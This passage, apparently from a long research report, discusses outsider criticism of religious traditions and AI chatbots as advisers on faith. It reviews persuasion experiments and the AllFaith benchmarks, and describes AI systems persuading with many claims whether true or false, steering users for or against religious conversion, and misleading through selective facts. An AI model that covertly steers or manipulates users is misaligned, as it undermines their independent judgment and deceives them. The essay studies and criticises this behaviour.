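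A teaching sometimes harms people outside the religion, as the deicide charge harmed Jews. If only insiders may speak, the people who know the harm most directly have no say. It seems reasonable, then, that people who live under a rule or suffer from it have a claim to be heard even where they have no right to decide, because they can supply facts that the deciders lack. They can also be mistaken, and hearing them does not oblige anyone to agree. Many women in Meru, for example, defended female genital cutting.

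### Arguing from premises one does not hold

An outsider can criticize a tradition without asking its members to adopt foreign standards. One way to do this is what Rawls calls reasoning from conjecture, which grew out of his work on public reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes public reason as the idea that the rules of common life must be justifiable to everyone they are meant to govern. If some believers think their faith forbids them to accept such rules, someone outside the faith can argue from what she believes their doctrine to be and try to show them that it permits more than they think.

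Suppose an atheist is talking to a Catholic in 1900 who believes that the state should suppress heresy. The atheist first says that she does not believe the Gospels. She then cites the parable in which Jesus tells the servants to let the weeds grow with the wheat until the harvest, and asks whether it allows a government to pull up the weeds now. The Catholic may reply that theologians have long read the parable differently, and she must then answer that reading or drop the point. Rawls calls this kind of argument conjecture. He requires it to be "sincere and not manipulative", and the speaker must say that she does not hold the premises. He also allows that the misunderstanding may be partly hers.

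The political theorist Andrew March gives a book-length example in *Islam and Liberal Citizenship* (2009). He asks whether Muslims can accept citizenship in a non-Muslim liberal state on Islamic grounds, and examines what jurists wrote about Muslims living under non-Muslim rule. Many taught that a Muslim who accepts a guarantee of safety in such a country owes its people loyalty to the agreement.

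*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman, 2012) defends arguing from religious premises one does not share against three objections. The first is that the speaker is insincere, because she offers reasons that do not move her. Admitting this removes the deception, though she could still quote only the verses that help her. A stricter test is whether she would tell the believer if she found that his premises supported the opposite conclusion. If she would not, she is using his faith to get the result she wants.

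The second objection is cultural imperialism. The speaker has usually settled on her conclusion in advance, so only the believer is expected to change position. Rawls's theory is open to this charge because, as Besch points out in *Public justification, political values, and domination*, it denies an equal say in what counts as justified to people who cannot accept certain political values, and conjecture is often aimed at these people. A speaker can reduce the imbalance by letting believers argue from her premises in turn and by taking seriously that they may be right. She cannot remove it if she also has the power to impose the result, as Cumber did in Meru.

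The third objection is that outsiders lack epistemic authority, meaning they don't know enough to interpret the tradition. Anyone can check an argument about what a text says, but some traditions hold that understanding it requires faith, training or ordination. In those traditions, an outsider's reading can only prompt someone qualified to look again. That can still help, since a question is sometimes all that a reformer inside the tradition needs.

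On balance, the method is respectful when the speaker discloses her own view, looks for counterevidence and leaves the decision to the believer, but manipulative when she picks whatever premise will persuade him. Even at its best, it shows only what follows if the believer's premises are true. Rawls designed it for the modest purpose of showing that believers can support a constitutional democracy, and using it to revise a doctrine about God is much more ambitious.

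### Which question each argument answers

| Argument | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Walzer's connected critic** | Acceptance, and fidelity to the group's own standards | Whether those standards are right |
| **MacIntyre's crisis** | Correctness, judged by the tradition's own standards | Who has the authority to declare the crisis over |
| **An-Na'im's internal debate** | Acceptance | Norms that believers will not give up |
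| **Outsiders can be right** | Correctness | Whether anyone inside will listen |
| **Silenced members** | Doubts about legitimacy, and about correctness | Whether the silenced would want the change |
| **Reasoning from conjecture** | Acceptance, and correctness if the premises hold | Whether the premises are true |

None of the three arguments for insiders shows that taking an idea from outside makes a new teaching illegitimate. Legitimacy depends on who decides and how, so the decision does have to come from inside. No Quaker could revise Catholic doctrine, and no American court could have written the declaration of 1965. Rawls makes the same distinction for democratic votes, which can produce legitimate law even when the result is not correct.

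The procedure can also fail when insiders make the decision. The elders of Meru were the recognized council and their vote was unanimous, but they voted during a violent emergency, at an official's suggestion, on a matter that custom had left to women. Those would be reasons to doubt the vote's legitimacy even if every elder had believed the ban was right.

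## AI systems as outside advisers on sacred values

Believers can now take their questions straight to an outsider such as ChatGPT, whereas Jules Isaac waited years for a half-hour meeting with a pope who would take up his criticism. OpenAI counts about 70 million religion-related requests to ChatGPT a week, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* (2026) reports that about 45 percent concern Islam and 34 percent Christianity. Some of these requests may be homework questions or searches for prayer times, so the count doesn't show how many people want moral advice.

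### What kind of outsider

A person can be an insider to a religious tradition by being a member, holding office, having grown up in it or arguing from its premises. AI systems have no membership, office or upbringing, but developers train them on so much text, including scripture and commentary, that they can quote a tradition's sources more widely than most of its members can. They come closest to being insiders by arguing from a tradition's premises, and the same system can argue from Catholic premises in one conversation and from Sunni premises in the next.

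Reasoning from conjecture requires a speaker to admit that she doesn't share the premises she argues from. An AI system can easily say this, but it is harder to say what view it holds instead, because its answers depend on choices its developers made in training, and users mostly can't see those choices.

An AI system also can't be punished as religious reformers have been. John Courtney Murray's superiors forbade him to publish, and Sudan hanged Mahmoud Taha. But the company that runs the system has customers, regulators and a reputation to protect, and these can affect what the system tells people. People may also trust it less because it risks nothing. Readers of Lester Bush's history of the priesthood bar knew that he belonged to the church he was writing about and could get into trouble with it.

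The intergroup sensitivity effect depends largely on what readers think of the critic's motives, and the experiments on it used human critics. A believer might see a chatbot as a hostile foreigner, a neutral reference book or the voice of a technology company. She has also asked for its opinion, unlike the Australians who read an English critic's remarks.

### How far conversations with AI change minds

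*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

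| Persuader | Number | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members of the public** | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Top performers in a persuasion tournament** | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Elite debaters** | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

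The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt their partner had lied (0.05). Hackenburg and other co-authors had already tested nearly 77,000 people in Britain and reported in *Science* in 2025 that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

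The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants talked with an AI system or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. These results come from a single conversation, so they may not apply to someone who talks to a chatbot every week.

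None of the policy questions was sacred to most participants in the way that a church's teaching is to its members. Conspiracy theories are a slightly closer comparison because people can be very attached to them, though few believe that God revealed them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI system reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In their surveys, Ginges and colleagues found that the wrong kind of offer can harden people who hold a sacred value, and 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour might do the same. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and many believers know little about how their church arrived at a teaching.

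### Labels and trust in clergy

A 2025 study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether people discount an argument when they know that AI wrote it. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, telling some that an expert AI model had written the message, telling others that a human policy expert had, and giving the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten participants believed them. In another 2025 study, Esther Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that people gave up conspiracy beliefs about as readily when they thought they were talking to a human expert as when they knew it was AI.

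Religious settings have produced different results. In 2023, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues reported that visitors to Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, who heard a sermon from a robot called Mindar found it less credible and gave less money than those who heard a human priest. The visitors had chosen which sermon to attend, so the researchers ran a controlled version at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where a robot or a priest delivered the same sermon, and got a similar result. They also had 274 American Christians read a sermon online, and those who thought an AI program had written it found it less credible than those who thought a human preacher had.

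These findings may be compatible. Readers can weigh the facts in a policy argument without knowing who assembled them, but a sermon also conveys that the preacher believes it and tries to live by it. If this difference explains the findings, believers will readily accept a date or a quotation from an AI system but be much slower to accept its judgment about what God wants.

Surveys show some of the same reluctance. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 73 percent of Americans thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Later that year the Barna Group, a Christian polling firm, reported that nearly a third of American adults considered spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. Barna did the research with Gloo, which sells technology to churches. The two findings are compatible, since someone who distrusts AI on the subject of God may trust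 their pastor no more.

### What the models say about religion now

Much of the recent evidence on how AI systems answer moral questions comes from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), made up of researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty et al., 2026) introduced the consortium's AllFaith benchmark, which tests whether AI models mention religion in answers about topics such as grief, marriage or forgiveness. The questions, taken from real chat transcripts and the consortium's partners, never mention religion directly. An answer got full credit for any reference to a religion or to a religious practice or leader. Across 27 models, about 8 percent of answers contained one.

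To judge whether that was too low, the researchers asked 1,125 American adults to rate ten questions each. Participants imagined each question coming up between two ordinary people and rated whether they would expect the answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was about 3 ("maybe"). More religious participants expected it more, but even non-religious ones gave moderate ratings. The models' answers correlated only weakly with these expectations (0.257).

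The design makes the gap look larger than it is, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. This is a sensible way to build a test that later models can improve on, but it can't show how often models leave out religion in general. Some of the scoring is also odd. In one published example, GPT-5.4 got no credit for answering 13.8 billion years to "How old is the universe?" In another, about a person who regrets many mistakes, the model suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", yet the researchers present its answer as one without religious content. They also contradict themselves on grief, saying in one place that models mention religion more on this subject and in another that it is among the subjects where models mention religion least.

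The consortium claimed more in its publicity than in its paper. CEFE-AI announced in *Multi-University Consortium Launches First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) that most respondents expected answers to include religious perspectives, and BYU's news page repeated the claim. An average answer of "maybe" is weak support for it. The announcement also quotes John Paul Kimes, a priest at Notre Dame and a co-author of the paper, on what happens when AI "actively excludes religious voices", but the paper states that the results are not evidence of anti-religious bias. The Latter-day Saint research foundation that surveyed church members about the priesthood bar in 2023 helped fund the work, and one of its staff is a co-author. None of the four universities is Muslim, although people ask ChatGPT about Islam more than any other religion.

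Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the researchers want models to recognize when religious resources are relevant without assuming that a user wants them. The host of a podcast from Sinai and Synapses, an organization that works on religion and science, criticized this approach while introducing Wingate. The host said that the consortium treats religion as one of many "special interests" seeking better treatment, and that religion then becomes "about itself" and no longer speaks for humanity as a whole.

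Evangelical researchers care more about whether a model states doctrine accurately than about how often it mentions religion. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026*, scored 46 models on theology, ethics, knowledge of the Bible and emotional attachment. Scores on ethics changed significantly when the question included words such as "according to Christianity". Graham and Noble also called pluralism, the habit of listing several religions' answers side by side, an unhelpful default for basic questions of theology or ethics. A model could satisfy AllFaith by mentioning clergy from several religions in one sentence and still score badly on this benchmark.

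A second AllFaith test is more directly about steering. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, had a simulated user tell a model that he had belonged to one religion all his life and felt drawn toward another. They tested every ordered pair of 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism. This gave 182 conversions for each of 20 models, or 3,640 answers in total. Another AI model rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Six people rated a sample of 28 answers and largely agreed with the AI's ratings.

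For each religion, the researchers then compared the average rating when the user wanted to join with the average when he wanted to leave. The two averages would be equal for an even-handed model, but they differed for every model tested. On average, the models favored Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism and disfavored Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. When the user was a Catholic drawn to Buddhism, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never told him to stay, but it asked whether he had explored Catholic contemplative traditions thoroughly, which a priest hoping to keep him might also have asked.

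Some of the differences may be reasonable. Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user about the serious psychological harm that former Jehovah's Witnesses report, and a careful friend might do the same. The disagreements among models are harder to justify. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while the others tended to encourage whatever the user proposed. Some models favored Buddhism and others disfavored it, but nearly all discouraged joining the Jehovah's Witnesses. The advice a believer gets therefore depends partly on which model she uses, except on the few points where nearly all models agree.

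### What religious authorities say about AI

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture, sets out a Catholic position on AI. It says that AI is unable "to replicate moral discernment" (quoted in LaPresse, 2025) and that people should neither treat it as a person nor deify it (reported by 9colonne). It calls putting something humans made in God's place idolatry, and says AI might tempt people more than older idols did because it seems to talk back.

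In an interview published in September 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had refused a request to create an artificial version of him that anyone could have an audience with online. In February 2026 he told the priests of Rome not to use AI to write their homilies. In May, in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, he urged the world to "disarm" AI (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). Its subtitle, *On Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, indicates a subject much broader than who may interpret doctrine.

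Latter-day Saint leaders have limited AI's role in the church and sought influence over the technology. In 2024 the church adopted principles for its own use of AI, under which AI should support a member's connection with God and not replace it. Gerrit W. Gong, one of the apostles, has pressed developers to portray religions accurately. KSL's *How does AI feel about faith?* quotes him as saying that AI needs the wisdom of the great religious and ethical traditions "to anchor" it. The church's belief in continuing revelation gives it a particular reason to limit AI's role, because no amount of text from past prophets would enable a machine to predict what God will tell future ones.

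No single office speaks for all Jews or all Muslims. Many Orthodox Jews hold that a binding answer must come from a rabbi who learned by serving under another rabbi and takes responsibility for his rulings. In 2019 Dubai's religious affairs department launched a "virtual ifta" service, which used AI to answer common questions about prayer. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, devoted its August 2025 international conference to training muftis in the age of AI. Its leaders accept AI as a tool but not as a mufti. In 2023 a rabbi from the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and Abdallah bin Bayyah, a prominent Muslim jurist, joined a Vatican archbishop in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles for developers.

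These authorities broadly agree that AI may inform believers but may not rule on what they must believe or do. This position serves their own interests, since AI competes with them for believers' questions, but accountability is a separate reason for it. If a rabbi rules badly, the questioner can go back to him and the rabbi's community can stop consulting him, whereas in most cases nobody in particular has to answer for what a chatbot tells someone.

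### The companies' consultations

Technology executives have been talking to the Vatican for nearly ten years. The Minerva Dialogues brought church leaders together with people from companies including Google and LinkedIn, according to USCCB. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of Leo's encyclical on May 25, 2026. Anthropic also met with Christian leaders, and later with leaders of other traditions, about how its Claude models should behave. Religious leaders and technology companies have discussed common principles in a separate effort called the Faith-AI Covenant.

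What any of this changed is hard to establish. Historians can trace the influence of Jewish advisers on *Nostra Aetate* because six dated drafts survive, but the public has no comparable record for an AI model. In May 2026, Wingate and colleagues reported almost no mentions of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, the published documents that describe how the two companies want their models to behave.

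Critics call the consultations public relations, because a company decides whom to invite, what to discuss and whether to act on the advice, and gains respectability from the photographs either way. Joseph Soloveitchik had similar reasons for warning Jews against theological dialogue with Catholics. But Cardinal Bea also chose his advisers and owed them nothing, and the council's text still changed. A company's motives for consulting people are a poor guide to the results. Companies could settle whether the advice makes a difference by running something like the conversion test before and after they take it, and publishing both sets of scores. The choice of guests matters too. Anthropic started with Christians, but if its users resemble OpenAI's, more of their religious questions are about Islam than Christianity.

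### One question, four answers

A Catholic woman might ask a chatbot whether her church is right to ordain only men. The church excludes her from office because she is a woman, much as the Latter-day Saint church excluded Black men because of their ancestry. She may have no one else she can safely ask. An adviser could answer in at least four ways.

| Role | What she hears |
|---|---|
| **Supplying history** | Paul mentions a woman named Phoebe as a deacon, or servant, of her church. In 1976 a papal biblical commission found that the New Testament alone doesn't settle the question. In 1994 John Paul II declared that the church has no authority to ordain women. |
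| **Laying out the tradition's arguments** | Defenders say that Jesus chose twelve men, that the church has always followed him, and that a priest represents Christ at the altar. Catholics who disagree say that Jesus was following the customs of his time, and that baptism makes men and women equal in Christ. |
| **Criticizing openly from outside** | The adviser thinks the rule is unjust to women. It explains why, and adds that it isn't arguing as a Catholic. |
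| **Steering** | The adviser never states a view. It picks facts, tone and follow-up questions so that she ends up where someone wants her, whether that is angry at the rule or content with it. |

The historical cases support the first role most strongly. A reader could accept Bush's history of the priesthood bar, or Isaac's point about where Jews lived before Jesus, without accepting either man's other views. In the same way, the woman can learn about the 1976 commission without anyone telling her that her church is unjust.

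But a historian's mistakes get caught. Bush corrected Stephen Taggart's account of the bar's origin within a few years. When a chatbot invents a quotation, its readers are scattered and mostly don't compare answers, and the persuasion experiments suggest that they won't notice. The adviser should therefore give her sources that she can open herself. An adviser could also mislead her with true statements, by bringing up Phoebe and leaving out the 1994 ruling, or the reverse. A system with hundreds of millions of users that did this would mislead many Catholics in the same direction.

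Laying out the tradition's own arguments also has good support. The bishops of 1965 gave up the deicide charge for reasons they found in Paul, and Abdullahi An-Na'im argued that reforms last when local people make the case from their own sources. The woman could take such arguments to her priest or bishop, who would recognize them. One of them draws on Paul's sentence that in Christ there is neither slave nor free, which also says there is neither male nor female.

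An honest adviser would also tell her how strong the other side is under Catholic rules. In 1995 the Vatican's doctrine office stated that the church had infallibly taught the exclusion of women from the priesthood, a claim that defenders of the ban on usury could not make so easily. Leaving this out would be the kind of selective quotation that Schwartzman worries about. Researchers can check an AI system for this fault more easily than they can check a person, because they can ask it the same question a thousand times, both as supporters and as opponents of the rule, and compare the answers. The conversion test used this method.

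AI advisers do the most damage when they all give the same answer. A tradition's internal debate continues because many people take part in it. If millions of believers get their summary of that debate from three or four systems, whichever reading those systems put first will start to look like the tradition's own, and the minority readings that reformers later need may fade. A rabbi who favors one reading affects only his congregation, and he has colleagues who disagree with him. Asking a system "according to whom?" helps a little, and Graham and Noble's results suggest that it changes the answer, but users have to know to ask.

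Open criticism has weaker support from the cases, since believers seldom changed because an outsider told them they were wrong. The experiments are less discouraging, because insiders' advantage as critics is modest and praise at the start removed much of it. Much of the objection to outside critics also seems to rest on a rule against interfering in other people's groups, which hardly applies when a member has asked for an opinion. Open criticism treats her as able to hear a view and reject it, and she may well think less of an adviser that dodges a direct question.

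The kind of criticism also matters. An adviser that told her the church needs to ordain women because it is short of priests would be asking her to give up a sacred rule for a practical benefit, the kind of trade that Tetlock and colleagues found that people consider offensive. If it instead argued that the rule conflicts with the equal dignity of the baptized, it would be setting one sacred value against another.

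It is honest to disclose that the criticism comes from outside, and from a machine, but the labeling studies give little reason to think this will protect the reader from being persuaded. It is also unclear whose opinion she would be hearing. A human critic can explain how she came to her view, and the reader can compare it with many other critics' views. A chatbot's view on women priests would reflect one company's training decisions, and a competitor's chatbot might give the opposite view.

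Steering has the least support, though it might work for a while. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of people who opposed a proposal supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with human persuaders. Most of the effect wore off. Girls defied the Meru ban at once, which shows what can happen when people in power treat a community's agreement as something to obtain.

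People can also expose a human manipulator more easily than an AI one. In 1962 every bishop at the council found the same anonymous book in his box, so they could discuss it and ask who had paid for it. Two Catholics who each talk privately with a chatbot have no common text to compare. The conversion test suggests that a chatbot can steer people without anyone intending it, in which case there is no human manipulator to expose. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could gain great influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

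Religious bodies would also lose the evidence that their members' independent judgments provide, though no single user would notice. Lay Catholics' rejection of *Humanae vitae* is some evidence against the teaching because millions of couples reached that judgment separately. If the same AI system had led them all to it, their agreement would count for little more than one opinion. Bishops could no longer find out what their people really thought about women priests by asking them.

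### The case against deference

An adviser that avoids steering a tradition's decisions may fail the people the tradition harms. Suppose a Black Latter-day Saint in 1965 had asked such an adviser whether his church was right to bar Black men from the priesthood. It would have given him the church's 1949 statement, the verses about Cain and the theory about spirits before birth, perhaps noting that some members disagreed. The adviser would have described the tradition accurately, and in doing so told a man who had done nothing wrong that his church thought he had probably deserved his exclusion.

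Susan Moller Okin's objection makes this problem worse, because a fair summary of the recorded arguments favors the people who recorded them. In the Catholic case, almost all of those people were men, and most were clergy, so an AI system that learned Catholic thought from Catholic books has learned very little from the women the rule excludes. Deference also harms the excluded people, not the adviser, for every year the tradition takes to reconsider. Black Latter-day Saints waited 126 years between Brigham Young's speech and Kimball's letter.

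The objection succeeds against an adviser that only repeats what the authorities say. It is weaker against one that also supplies history, because a good history of the priesthood bar would have included Elijah Abel's ordination and the lack of any known revelation behind the rule. It should also include the testimony of the people affected, wherever it survives. If the man had then asked what the adviser itself thought, it could have told him that the rule was wrong and why, and none of this would have required steering him.

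A ten-year-old who asks an AI adviser about the genital cutting her grandmother has planned for her needs to know that it will injure her and who can help her. Michael Walzer preferred criticism from insiders, but he allowed anyone to invoke the basic rules against violence. The exclusion of women from the Catholic priesthood is different because it involves no violence and many Catholic women defend it. An adviser may still judge it unjust, but it should expect thoughtful people to disagree.

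Defenders of steering can object to these limits because open criticism often fails and gentle manipulation might spare people years of harm. But nobody can permit manipulation only by advisers that happen to be right. A company confident enough to nudge Catholics toward women priests could as easily nudge Jehovah's Witnesses out of their religion, and nearly all the models that Israelsen and colleagues tested already leaned that way. Open debate also lets people correct mistakes. When the council's text on the Jews went wrong in 1964, bishops could read it, object to it on the floor and get it changed.
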